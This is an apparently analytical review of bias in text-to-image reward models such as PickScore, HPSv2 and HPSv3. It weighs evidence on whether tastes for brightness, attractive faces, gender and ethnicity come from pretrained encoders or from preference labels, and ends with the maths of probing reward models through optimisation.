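All twelve differences point the same way, although they are tiny for FLUX.1 Fill. One might worry that a model asked to rate colour would rate how good the colour is instead of how vivid. That seems unlikely here. GPT-4 gave the PickScore-trained BrushNet lower ratings on all three properties but a higher mark for overall quality, 82.7 against 79.9. (An average of pixel values would still be a better measure of brightness.)

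### Different tastes, but probably not opposite ones

The ratings table omits the untrained generators. Without them, we can't rule out that both reward models pushed BrushNet towards vivid colour, with HPSv2 pushing harder than PickScore. Plain CLIP similarity was one of the nine reward models, but the table also omits the generator trained with it, which would have been a useful baseline.

The scores that Shen and colleagues report for other purposes help to fill this gap. If the two tastes were opposite, training a generator with HPSv2 should lower its PickScore, and the reverse. These are the changes from the untrained generator:

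| Generator and benchmark | PickScore, after training with PickScore | PickScore, after training with HPSv2 | HPSv2, after training with PickScore | HPSv2, after training with HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet, BrushBench | +0.121 | +0.004 | −0.187 | +0.309 |
| BrushNet, EditBench | +0.116 | +0.109 | −0.143 | +0.666 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | +0.014 | +0.029 | +0.054 | +0.129 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench | +0.012 | +0.021 | +0.078 | +0.126 |

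Training with HPSv2 never lowered the PickScore, and with FLUX.1 Fill it raised the PickScore more than training with PickScore did. The only conflict was with BrushNet, where training with PickScore lowered the HPSv2 score. Both scores also reflect how well the image matches the prompt and how cleanly it is drawn, so gains in those could hide a disagreement over colour. Still, the results fit two reward models with different biases better than two with opposite biases.

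The supposed preference for few details is the least certain part of the claim. In the tests by Ba and colleagues, PickScore favoured the richer picture slightly more often than HPSv2 did. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* also reports that training a generator with PickScore and with HPSv2.1 gave comparable visual quality. However, that training method is meant to cancel biases specific to one reward model, so it may have removed the difference that Shen and colleagues saw.

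Shen and colleagues also tuned the training settings separately for each reward model in their experiments on larger amounts of data. On BrushNet, they used a learning rate of 0.00001 for HPSv2 and 0.0000001 for PickScore, a hundredfold difference. If the rated pictures came from those tuned runs, part of the gap in vividness would reflect how far each generator had moved from its starting point.

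### Do the labels explain the difference?

The extended paper also investigates where the two tastes come from. Shen and colleagues drew 1,000 labelled pairs from each model's training data and had GPT-4 rate both pictures in each pair. The table gives the average rating of the preferred pictures minus that of the rejected ones.

| Training data | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
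| HPSv2's dataset | +1.4 | +3.6 | +4.1 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

They conclude that the data are a natural explanation for the biases of both models. This is persuasive for HPSv2, because its annotators tended to choose the picture with more vivid colour and busier composition, and the model learned to reward such pictures. Many of its pairs contain images from two different generators, so the more vivid picture may often have won because a better generator made it. The bias would be label-derived either way under the definitions used here.

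The explanation is incomplete for PickScore. Pick-a-Pic's users were close to indifferent on all three properties, and training on their labels doesn't make a model favour dim, plain pictures. It would more likely leave CLIP's initial preference unchanged or weaken it. The labels explain the difference well if PickScore is only more neutral than HPSv2, but if it favours muted colour, something other than these averages must be responsible.

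That second reading is better supported, and it makes PickScore and HPSv2 good evidence that at least some aesthetic bias comes from the preference labels. But the labels aren't the only difference between the two models, since the two teams also trained different parts of the network. The comparison also can't reveal a bias that both models inherited from the vision encoder.

Cleaner label swaps already exist, but nobody has used them to measure aesthetic bias. In *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) used GPT-4 Vision, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, to label 1.2 million choices between generated pictures. It gave each picture separate ratings for match to the prompt, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness. They trained one reward model, VP-Score, on the average of the four ratings, and four others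 on one kind of rating each. Those four use the same pictures and architecture and differ only in their labels. Testing them on brightened photographs would show whether training on the aesthetic ratings produces a preference for brightness that training on the harmlessness ratings doesn't. It may well do so, since one of GPT-4 Vision's written explanations lists good exposure and vibrant colours among a picture's strengths. Wu, Huang and Wei report only accuracy, which was lower for each of the four than for VP-Score.

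They also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 without a reward model, using a form of direct preference optimisation on four label sets in turn: their own, Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward's and one from the Human Preference Score project. The generator therefore had no CLIP or BLIP score to learn from. If the generator trained on HPSv2-style labels had come out brighter than the one trained on Pick-a-Pic, the labels would be the obvious cause. But the results consist of human votes on overall preference and a few sample pictures, with no measurements of brightness.

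### CLIP and BLIP on the same labels

Two teams have trained both CLIP and BLIP on one label set. Xu and colleagues did so for ImageReward, and Wu, Huang and Wei did so for VP-Score. Both tested on ImageReward's test set:

| Training labels | CLIP | BLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, about 4,000 prompts | 61.9% | 64.7% | 2.8 |
| ImageReward, about 8,000 prompts | 63.0% | 65.1% | 2.2 |
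| VP-Score, 1.2 million choices by GPT-4 Vision | 65.9% | 66.3% | 0.4 |

The gap between the encoders narrows as the number of labels grows, as expected if more labels reduce the encoder's influence. But the first two rows are too close to distinguish with confidence, and the last row differs in the source of its labels as well as their number. Wu, Huang and Wei conclude that BLIP is the better choice, although on their other two test sets it led CLIP by 0.3 points on one and trailed by 0.2 on the other.

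Neither experiment changes only the encoder, because the BLIP versions also combine image and text differently. Xu and colleagues suggest that this difference and the way BLIP's developers cleaned its training captions explain part of BLIP's lead.

More importantly, accuracy is a very poor measure of taste. The two VP-Score models were wrong on 34.1% and 33.7% of pairs. They could disagree on anywhere from less than 1% of the test pairs, if they made the same mistakes, to 68%, if they had none in common. With almost equal accuracy, one could still favour vivid pictures and the other muted ones.

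*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) compares ImageReward with two newer reward models trained on the same human labels, one of which also uses extra training pairs designed to improve visual reasoning. The paper uses each model to fine-tune two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and SANA, and scores the resulting images with the LAION predictor. The scores differed only slightly between reward models. This fits the idea that shared labels lead to shared aesthetic preferences, but the test was meant to check that the extra pairs did not harm aesthetics, not to compare encoders. A single LAION score could also hide opposite changes in brightness and style.

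### Diffusion models as the base

In 2025 and 2026, several teams built reward models on image generators instead of CLIP or a vision-language model. Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step. A reward model can use their internal features much as it would use CLIP's.

*DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a diffusion model should capture how a picture looks better than CLIP does. According to the paper, CLIP's features represent what a picture contains but neglect composition and aesthetics, because CLIP learned to match images with text, whereas a generator has to represent composition and aesthetics to produce a convincing picture. This overstates CLIP's weakness, because simple probes on its features predict ratings of beauty well. But a diffusion model learns from a very different task, which makes it a valuable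 addition to a grid of encoders and labels.

Their reward model uses most of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it on 1.4 million labelled pairs, assembled the same way as HPSv3's training data, and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights. The figures are accuracies on four test sets for models trained on 256-pixel images.

| Starting weights | Passes through the data | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
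|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 52.4% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 59.3% |
| Random | 3 | 53.7% | 59.0% | 70.1% | 63.0% |
| Pretrained | 1 | 62.9% | 72.1% | 80.1% | 71.9% |

Zhang and colleagues use the table to show that pretraining is essential for accuracy. The randomly initialised network is more relevant to the question of inheritance because it had no pretrained bias to inherit, so any aesthetic bias it has must come from the labels, the architecture or the training procedure. (A separate network compresses the images first, and that one was presumably still pretrained.) The randomly initialised network scored 70.1% on HPSv2's test, higher than CLIP's score without preference training, so a network can learn a fair amount from the labels alone. The paper doesn't compare its brightness bias with that of the pretrained version, which would directly measure what pretraining adds.

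It does have some indirect evidence that reward models trained on similar labels score images similarly. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the diffusion-based model raised the generator's average HPSv3 score from 8.95 to 10.07, while fine-tuning it with HPSv3, using the same algorithm, raised it only to 9.71. The two reward models have very different pretraining, yet images that score well on one evidently score well on the other. But fine-tuning with PickScore, which has a different encoder and mostly different labels, also raised the score to 9.64, so much of the gain may come from better images that any competent reward model would score higher.

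*DiT-Reward* (2026) keeps the labels fixed and varies how much of the base model is trained. It compares training only a small head on a frozen Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with training the whole network. Full training added 9.5 percentage points of accuracy on ImageReward's test, 5.8 on PickScore's, 7.6 on HPSv2's and 5.3 on HPSv3's. The same two models could show whether inherited aesthetic biases last longer in a frozen network, as theory and the experiments on image classifiers suggest. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) and *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) also put small scoring networks on pretrained generators. *Latent Reward Registers* keeps the generator frozen and can score images that are still mostly noise. Like the other diffusion studies, all three papers compare models on accuracy.

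A reward model built on a diffusion model may well inherit aesthetic biases from it. If the diffusion model's training images were filtered with the LAION predictor, as they were for the original Stable Diffusion, the reward model could inherit some of that predictor's biases without using CLIP itself.

HPSv3 raises a different problem because its base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, combines a vision encoder with a large language model. Its higher scores for conventional, cheerful pictures might come from how the vision encoder represents them, or from what the language model learned about what is pleasant. Swapping the whole base model could show that it affects this bias, but not which component is responsible. To separate the two, a grid of experiments would need vision-language models that share a vision encoder but have different language models, or the reverse.

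### Love and freedom

The best controlled experiment on inheritance concerns text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained language reward models from different base models on identical preference data. They measured each model's preference between agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love", "family" and "friendship"). The word lists come from a dictionary that psychologists had validated.

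To measure the preference, they had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how high agency words and communion words ranked. Among ten published reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. When they asked for the worst thing instead, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's *d* of about 0.4, or 0.4 standard deviations). The same difference already appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave these words before any reward model training.

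An earlier analysis of the same ten models found that the choice of base model explained 27% of the variation in how much their word rankings differed from one another. A grid for images would produce the same kind of figure. But the ten models came from several developers who used their own data and methods, so part of the 27% could be due to those differences.

In the controlled part of their study, Christian and colleagues trained both Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on each of two preference collections, Skywork (about 77,000 pairs) and samples of up to 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

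The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over about the first 4,000 steps, then stayed roughly constant for the last two thirds of the run. Training on the labels changed both models. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The source of the labels made little difference, but the quantity mattered. It took about 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap substantially.

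Two results suggest that threshold may be too low. Christian and colleagues also trained a reward model from Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. After 100,000 pairs, it still differed from the other two. They also tested published Llama and Gemma reward models whose developers had used more than 630,000 pairs, and these still showed a striking gap. The training method is a likely reason, because it keeps the part of the base model that predicts words and penalises changes that would damage it. Christian and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more targeted experiments.

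### What carries over to images

The text experiment shows that ordinary Bradley–Terry training on a large set of human preferences can leave a bias from pretraining intact. Image reward models use the same loss, so we can't assume that training on labels has erased any biases they inherited from CLIP. The case for label-derived biases in HPSv2 doesn't rule this out, since a model can learn some biases from its labels and keep others from its encoder.

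The threshold of 100,000 pairs is much less likely to apply to image reward models. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the base model's weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Kirstain and colleagues trained all of PickScore's weights on about five times as many examples, so training had more opportunity to weaken an inherited taste. ImageReward was trained on far fewer pairs with most of its layers frozen, so its training was closer to that of the text models.

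The properties being tested also differ. Preference data for language models mostly compare long answers to requests, and few of those comparisons depend on whether love is greater than freedom, whereas brightness and colour differ in almost every pair of images. Labels can correct a bias only if the compared items differ in the relevant property, so an inherited bias toward brightness should fade faster than one toward agency or communion. The text result is a better guide to properties that seldom differ between paired images, such as an artistic tradition that the generators rarely imitate.

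The choice of encoders could also make inheritance harder to see in images. Llama and Gemma had visibly different biases to begin with, but CLIP, OpenCLIP and BLIP all learned from captioned web pictures and may share most of theirs. Comparing them could then show a small gap even if each passes on a large bias. However, PickScore and HPSv2 start with CLIP's complete scoring rule, much like the text models that kept their original word-predicting part. Unlike those text models, PickScore and HPSv2 had no added penalty for moving away from their starting point.

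The text findings apply more directly to HPSv3 than to any other image reward model because its base includes a Qwen language model. Its seven-billion-parameter base is also worth examining because Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama and Gemma grows with model size. However, HPSv3 was trained on about 1.5 million pairs, far more than any of the text models, so its labels could have overcome an inherited bias that persisted in those models. Ma and colleagues have already trained reward models on three different bases to compare their accuracy. Scoring one set of brightened photographs with all three models would provide the first column of an image grid.

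## Tracing a taste from human raters into the scores

If a reward model learned a taste from its labels, that taste should appear in people who rate images, in the labels and in the trained model, but not in the original encoder. Mannering and colleagues looked for a taste for attractive faces in people and in models, but did not examine the published label sets. Cai and colleagues examined the label sets and the models for gender and ethnic preferences, but ran no experiment on raters.

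### Ranking faces for quality

Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the responses of 47. Half the faces in the survey were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and half came from a generator trained on that collection, but the researchers told participants that all of them were AI-generated. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference", then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

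The main test uses only the two photographs in each set, so a generator's mistakes can't explain the ranking. For each participant, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences over all the sets. Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher, even when asked to judge only technical quality. The averages were above zero under both instructions, with p-values of 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference.

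The difference was larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), so the wording of a labelling task probably affects how much of this taste enters the labels. The paper gives p-values but not the size of the differences, so it is unclear how large this effect is. Trustworthiness had a weaker link with the rankings and familiarity had none. The instruction did not significantly affect either link.

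Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, which Mannering and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. Someone who has just ranked a face first may rate it as more attractive to be consistent. That could also produce the instruction effect, since people who ranked by aesthetic preference have more reason to make the two answers agree. Taking the attractiveness ratings from a separate group would settle whether consistency explains these results.

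### A simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards of image generators turn votes between pairs of pictures into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A generator rated *g* points above another should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400))

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate such a contest 10,000 times. From each set they entered the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face, whose attractiveness averaged 34.1 and 67.9 respectively. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of the time. When they entered the more attractive photograph and the less attractive generated face (averaging 63.5 and 53.7), the photographs finished about 12 points ahead, equivalent to winning 52% of the time.

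The researchers conclude that attractiveness largely decides the winner, regardless of the type of image. The second contest had a much smaller gap in attractiveness, so a smaller lead was to be expected. But a straight line through the two results would put the photographs about 19 points behind at equal attractiveness. Under the fidelity instruction, the photographs narrowly lost even when they were more attractive. It is therefore doubtful that participants saw them as technically better, which weakens the claim that attractiveness overrode fidelity. The simulation also uses pairs chosen to make the point, and the researchers present it as a possible vulnerability, not a measurement of any real leaderboard.

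### Editing one attribute at a time

To test the reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 CelebA-HQ portraits with a tool that can strengthen or weaken one facial attribute. They made four edits of random strength to each portrait for each of 40 attributes, 16,000 pictures in all, and scored every picture against the caption "a photo of a face". The table gives the correlation between edit strength and score. For CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, "attractive" was not among the five most strongly correlated attributes, so only an upper limit on its correlation is known.

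| Scorer | "Attractive" | Two strongest other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes −0.39, wearing necklace −0.34 |
| LAION predictor | at most 0.31 in size | blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |
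| CLIP | at most 0.27 in size | heavy makeup −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores associated with the edit, is 46% for HPSv2.1 and 9% for ImageReward. "Attractive" ranks first for four of the five preference models, though only by a small margin for MPS.

The editor learned what "attractive" means from labelled celebrity portraits, so making a face more attractive may also make it younger, slimmer or more heavily made up, smooth its skin, or change the lighting. The correlations therefore show that the scores rise with a set of features that people call attractive, but do not show which feature is responsible.

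The vague caption isn't the cause of the correlation with attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with an empty caption, with captions naming the edited attribute (such as "a photo of a man's face"), and with a language model's description of each picture. The detailed descriptions usually reduced the correlation but eliminated it only for ImageReward.

### Real photographs

Editing can also damage a picture, and some edits may damage it more than others, so Mannering and colleagues tested unedited photographs. They focused on HPSv3 because its training data included real images. HPSv3 scores correlated at 0.35 with the beauty ratings in SCUT-FBP5500, a set of portraits rated from 1 to 5. The correlation was also 0.35 on CelebA-HQ, where faces are labeled either attractive or not.

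They also fitted a lasso regression, which predicts the score *y* from the 40 CelebA-HQ attributes *a* while penalising large weights. In its usual form it minimises

(1/2*n*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *w* · *a*ᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|

As λ rises, the weights drop to zero one after another. "Attractive" lasted until λ reached 0.63, while the next attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. Which attribute lasts longest adds no new information, because it is always the one with the highest plain correlation with the score. The size of the gap is more informative, because it indicates that youth and makeup, which go with attractiveness in these portraits, predict little of the score once the regression accounts for attractiveness.

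These tests remove the editing problem and bring back an older one. Photographs of attractive celebrities may also have better lighting, sharper focus or more flattering poses. The two kinds of test have different weaknesses and agree on the direction, which makes a real taste for attractive faces in HPSv3 likely. For the other models, the evidence rests mostly on edited pictures. (One striking example has an obviously flawed face from the 2022 generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 outscoring a clean but unattractive one from GPT-Image-2, released in 2026, on four reward models. PickScore's margin of 0.49 amounts to a 62% predicted chance of winning.)

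### What happens to generated faces

Training a generator to raise these scores changes its faces in the same direction. Mannering and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 as the reward, and a generator of celebrity faces with PickScore. Average estimated attractiveness rose over three rounds of training for both generators.

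They also tried the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", for which the generator PixArt-α produced faces with an average estimate of 0.15. After 20 steps of adjusting the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score, the average estimate was 0.87. The score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 while the pictures moved away from the prompt. For SDXL-Turbo, another generator, the estimate rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

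Gender and age also shifted. In a longer run with 300 PixArt-α faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, according to an automatic classifier. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The attractiveness estimator was trained on human labels that may favour young women, so the rise in estimated attractiveness may partly reflect the shift in age and gender. Fine-tuning also removed visible faults, which could raise the estimate even if the face's features stayed the same.

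### Does the taste appear only with preference training?

Mannering and colleagues argue that the bias toward attractiveness comes from human preference data. They treat CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls that were not trained on such data. Neither control has attractiveness among its strongest correlations, and several of the preference models started from CLIP.

The simplest explanation is that PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 learned from human choices to score attractive faces higher. The comparison with CLIP supports this, most clearly for lipstick. As the editor adds lipstick, CLIP's score falls (−0.31) and PickScore's rises (0.51). If PickScore had only kept CLIP's starting preference, its score would fall too. HPSv3 is further evidence, because it has a different encoder from PickScore and HPSv2.1 but also ranks "attractive" first.

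CLIP is an imperfect control here. The paper cites OpenAI's original CLIP, whereas PickScore and HPSv2.1 were built on a larger OpenCLIP network. Because the table lists only five attributes per model, CLIP's correlation with attractiveness could also be as high as 0.27, just below ImageReward's 0.30. A plain caption may also hide any link in CLIP between attractive faces and praise. A stricter test would be to score the same edits against "good photo" and "bad photo" using the right OpenCLIP checkpoint.

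Adding bushy eyebrows raises the scores of CLIP (0.33), ImageReward (0.32), HPSv2.1 (0.48) and HPSv3 (0.38). This shared preference isn't good evidence of a taste inherited from CLIP, because ImageReward and HPSv3 don't use CLIP. The edit more probably changes something that all four models reward, such as sharpness or contrast around the eyes.

The LAION predictor's head was trained on human ratings, though not on choices between pairs, so the predictor is not the intended control. Its strongest correlations also show more of a pattern than Mannering and colleagues acknowledge. The score rises with blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows and falls with moustaches. This fits the audit by Taylor and colleagues, where images captioned as women scored high more often.

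The predictor shows that training on human ratings with CLIP features doesn't always make attractiveness the leading attribute. CLIP's features probably contain the information, since even simpler encoders predict the appeal of faces well. The difference was in the ratings, which came mostly from photography contests, where portraits competed with landscapes and still lifes. Pairs of images made from the same prompt compare one face with another much more often, so a model has far more opportunity to learn which faces people choose.

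### Is ImageReward different because of its instructions?

ImageReward's scores have the weakest link with attractiveness, and its instructions to annotators emphasize personal or aesthetic preference the least. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, told annotators to rank by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". Mannering and colleagues suggest, based on their own experiment on wording, that the instructions help explain ImageReward's result. Another possible reason they give is that ImageReward's annotators rated each picture on several qualities before ranking, which may have made them slower and more attentive. In the user study, people who took longer showed somewhat less bias, although the link wasn't statistically significant.

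That is plausible, but ImageReward differs from PickScore and HPSv2.1 in almost everything else. It uses BLIP, most of its layers stayed frozen during training, and it had far fewer labels. Any of these could have limited what it learned about faces. Two of its five strongest attributes, bushy eyebrows and necklaces, are also among CLIP's, with the same signs. ImageReward may have stayed closer to its pretrained encoder, but the test didn't include BLIP.

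To isolate the effect of the instructions, one would collect two sets of labels for the same pictures, one under each wording, and train a separate copy of the same encoder on each set. Mannering and colleagues already have the two wordings, but 47 people's rankings are far too few to train a reward model.

### Gender in the labels and in the scores

The attractiveness study's evidence is weakest on the labels. Its participants were not the people who labelled Pick-a-Pic or HPSv2's dataset, and the researchers did not check whether the chosen faces in those datasets are more attractive than the rejected ones. Cai and colleagues examined those datasets' labels directly for gender and ethnicity. They used a language model to identify the activity and any people named in each caption, and three vision-language models to classify the people in the pictures. This left 28,783 labelled pairs from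 HPSv2's dataset and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic.

On gender, the labels in HPSv2's dataset and the scores of HPSv2.0 both favour men, as the comparison with CLIP showed. The labels favour men in 18 of 26 activities, a majority that coin tosses would match or exceed only about 4% of the time. The model's scores favour men in all seven ethnic groups, by amounts ranging from 0.48 standard deviations for East Asian people to 0.73 for Black people.

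The counts show agreement only in direction, because an activity in which men won 51% of the pairs counts the same as one in which they won 90%. They can't show whether HPSv2.0 reproduced its annotators' preference or exaggerated it. Some captions may also have named a man, in which case choosing the picture of a man was following the prompt. The paper doesn't say whether the counts exclude those captions.

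The later release, HPSv2.1, started from the same kind of encoder but shows no such preference for men, so the change in training data is the most likely cause. But that data has not been released, so Cai and colleagues could not compare the model with the labels it was trained on.

### Ethnicity, where a model departs from its labels

For ethnicity, Cai and colleagues scored pictures of people from seven groups against prompts that mentioned no ethnicity, such as "A person is baking" cookies. They standardised the scores and averaged them for each group and activity, giving *z*ₑ for group *e*. They then converted these averages into shares:

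share of group *e* = exp(*z*ₑ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

If there were no preference, each group would have a share of one seventh, or 14.3%. The table shows how many percentage points each group's share is above or below that.

| Group | CLIP | PickScore | HPSv2.0 | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | +1.8 | +0.7 | −4.2 | −1.9 |
| East Asian | +1.4 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Southeast Asian | +0.9 | +1.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
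| Black | 0.0 | +2.8 | −0.7 | −3.2 |
| Latino | −0.1 | −1.2 | +2.4 | +3.8 |
| Middle Eastern | −1.1 | −2.7 | +3.2 | +2.1 |
| Indian | −3.0 | −3.9 | +0.7 | −0.8 |

White people had the largest share in both label sets, 43% in HPSv2's and 40% in Pick-a-Pic's, and Cai and colleagues interpret this as a strong preference among annotators. If so, HPSv2.0 departs sharply from its labels, because it gives White people the lowest share and Middle Eastern people, who make up 2% of the people depicted in the dataset, the highest.

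CLIP's starting preference can't explain this departure, although an encoder's influence could appear in such cases. CLIP gave White people the highest share of any group, so HPSv2.0 moved away from both its encoder's preference and the supposed preference in its labels. The encoder could still have contributed indirectly if CLIP represents certain skin tones similarly to something the annotators rewarded, such as warm light.

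A simpler possibility is that the annotators had no such preference. A 43% share is evidence of one only if White people made up less than 43% of the people in the pictures on offer. Generators draw White people very often when a prompt doesn't specify ethnicity. If half the pictures on offer showed White people, a 43% share would mean that annotators chose them less often than chance. The gender analysis avoids this problem by comparing the two pictures within each pair. The same comparison for ethnicity would show whether HPSv2.0 departed from its labels at all.

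PickScore's biases are more likely than HPSv2.0's to be inherited from CLIP. PickScore ranks the seven groups in much the same order as CLIP, with a rank correlation of 0.75, whereas HPSv2.0 nearly reverses the order (−0.79). PickScore's average gender preference is also close to CLIP's, and only 7 of the 16 measures that Cai and colleagues tested changed significantly from CLIP, compared with 14 for HPSv2.0. One would expect this if Pick-a-Pic's users had no strong preferences on these traits and CLIP's initial preferences partly survived.

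Seven groups are too few for us to be very confident in a rank correlation, though, and PickScore did change. For example, it moved significantly towards Black and East Asian people.

That last result seems to conflict with the attractiveness study, in which fine-tuning a generator with PickScore often turned non-white faces white. The generator was trained on celebrity portraits, mostly of white people, so fine-tuning may have reached higher-scoring faces most easily among the kinds of faces it already generated most often. A change in generated faces can therefore come from the generator as well as from the reward model.

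### How far annotators agree

A taste can enter the labels only when it affects which picture raters choose, and that depends partly on how much the pictures differ in other ways. Agreement in the test set of Wu and colleagues averaged 78.1%, but it was 93.1% when one picture came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, and only 65.2% when the pictures came from two versions of Stable Diffusion.

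The weaker generators appear only in the test set. The training images came from CogView2, DALL·E 2 and the two versions of Stable Diffusion, along with some photographs. Agreement averages 65% across the six pairings of those four generators, close to the 65.3% that Xu and colleagues found between two of ImageReward's annotators. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* cites a lower figure for HPSv2's dataset, 59.7%, but doesn't explain why it differs from 78.1%.

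If each annotator independently chooses the more popular picture with probability *p*, two of them agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 78% then corresponds to a typical split of about 87 to 13, and agreement of 65% to about 77 to 23. Disagreement doesn't create a bias by itself, because random choices favour no visual property. But low agreement suggests that the pictures are close in quality, in which case smaller considerations decide the label. Raters can reject a badly distorted picture without caring about faces, but a widely shared liking for attractive people can settle the choice between two clean portraits.

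Better labelling practice doesn't necessarily remove such a taste. According to *HPSv3*, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, but the filter for high agreement keeps pairs in which nearly everyone chose the more attractive face. HPSv3's correlation of 0.52 is lower than HPSv2.1's, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the filter.

Because Wu and colleagues did not record which annotator made which choice in HPSv2's dataset, it is also impossible to check whether a few annotators account for most of an aesthetic preference in the labels. They warned annotators about names garbled by machine translation, so at least some annotators judged the images against translated prompts. This may have led them to give more weight to an image's appearance and less to how well it matched the prompt.

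### What the annotators had to choose from

The mix of generators in HPSv2's training set could also have taught the model to reward attractive faces. If the best generator also drew the most attractive faces, the model could have learned to favour those faces even when raters chose the images for their sharper detail.

Pick-a-Pic carries a similar risk. Kirstain and colleagues report that users usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned for photorealism, to Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their app also kept the preferred picture on screen and replaced only the rejected one, so one appealing portrait could win several comparisons in a row, and each comparison became a training example.

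ImageReward's pictures all came from Stable Diffusion, so differences between generators were less likely to link attractive faces with better pictures. This may be another reason for its low correlation. Researchers could test this without new annotators by running an attractiveness estimator over the portraits in Pick-a-Pic and comparing chosen with rejected faces, first across generators and then within a single one. If the chosen faces were more attractive only when comparing across generators, PickScore would have learned the taste from which pictures were shown to users rather than from what users like in a face.

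## What optimised images reveal about a reward model

Tests on fixed images find only the biases that someone thought to test for. Researchers can find others without guessing them in advance by optimising a generator for higher scores from a reward model and observing how its images change. If the images turn glossy under one reward model and dim under another, the two models probably differ in a way that their accuracy figures would not have shown.

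### Why maximising a score exposes its tastes

Many fine-tuning methods raise the average reward while adding a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, give the ideal outcome of this trade-off as

*p*\*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(λ *r*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original generator makes picture *x*, *r*(*x*) is the picture's reward, and λ is the force of the optimiser. High-scoring pictures become much more frequent, but only if the generator could already make them.

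Suppose the brightness of the generator's pictures follows a bell curve with variance σ², and the reward model has a bias that adds *w* to the reward for each unit of brightness. The brightness of the optimised pictures then follows the same bell curve, shifted by λ*w*σ².

The reward model in the earlier example ended with a weight of 2.20 for match to the prompt and 0.50 for brightness. If the generator already follows prompts reliably, match might have a variance of only 0.04, while brightness has a variance of 1. With λ = 2, optimisation then raises match by 0.18 units and brightness by 1 unit. Brightness changes more than five times as much, despite having less than a quarter of the weight, because the generator's images varied much more in brightness than in match.

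Properties that don't affect the reward can change too. If this generator's brighter pictures also tend to have less detail, with a covariance of −0.5, detail falls by half a unit. In general, property *j* shifts by λ Σₖ *w*ₖ Cov(*j*,*k*). Real reward models aren't linear, so this formula is only a guide to small changes.

*MIRA* (2025) gives an example in which the reward's preference is known in advance. The reward was brightness, and the prompt asked for a black animal. After 50 steps of an existing optimisation method, the image was overly white and unrealistic.

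### Optimising the starting noise

That test changed only the noise from which the generator starts. Abdel Magid and colleagues probe reward models the same way, using the ReNO method:

1. Draw a block of random numbers, ε, and have a one-step generator *G* turn it and the prompt *p* into a picture.
2. Score the picture with the reward model *R*.
3. Trace the score back through the reward model and the generator to find how a small change in each random number would affect it.
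4. Adjust the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the score, then make a new picture and repeat.

One step is

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + η ∇[ *K*(εₜ) + λ*R*(*G*(εₜ, *p*), *p*) ]

where η sets the step size, λ weights the reward, and *K* keeps the numbers close to ordinary random noise, which is all the generator has learned to handle. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran 100 steps with η = 5 and capped the size of the gradient. They also ran some tests with a negative λ, which lowers the score instead.

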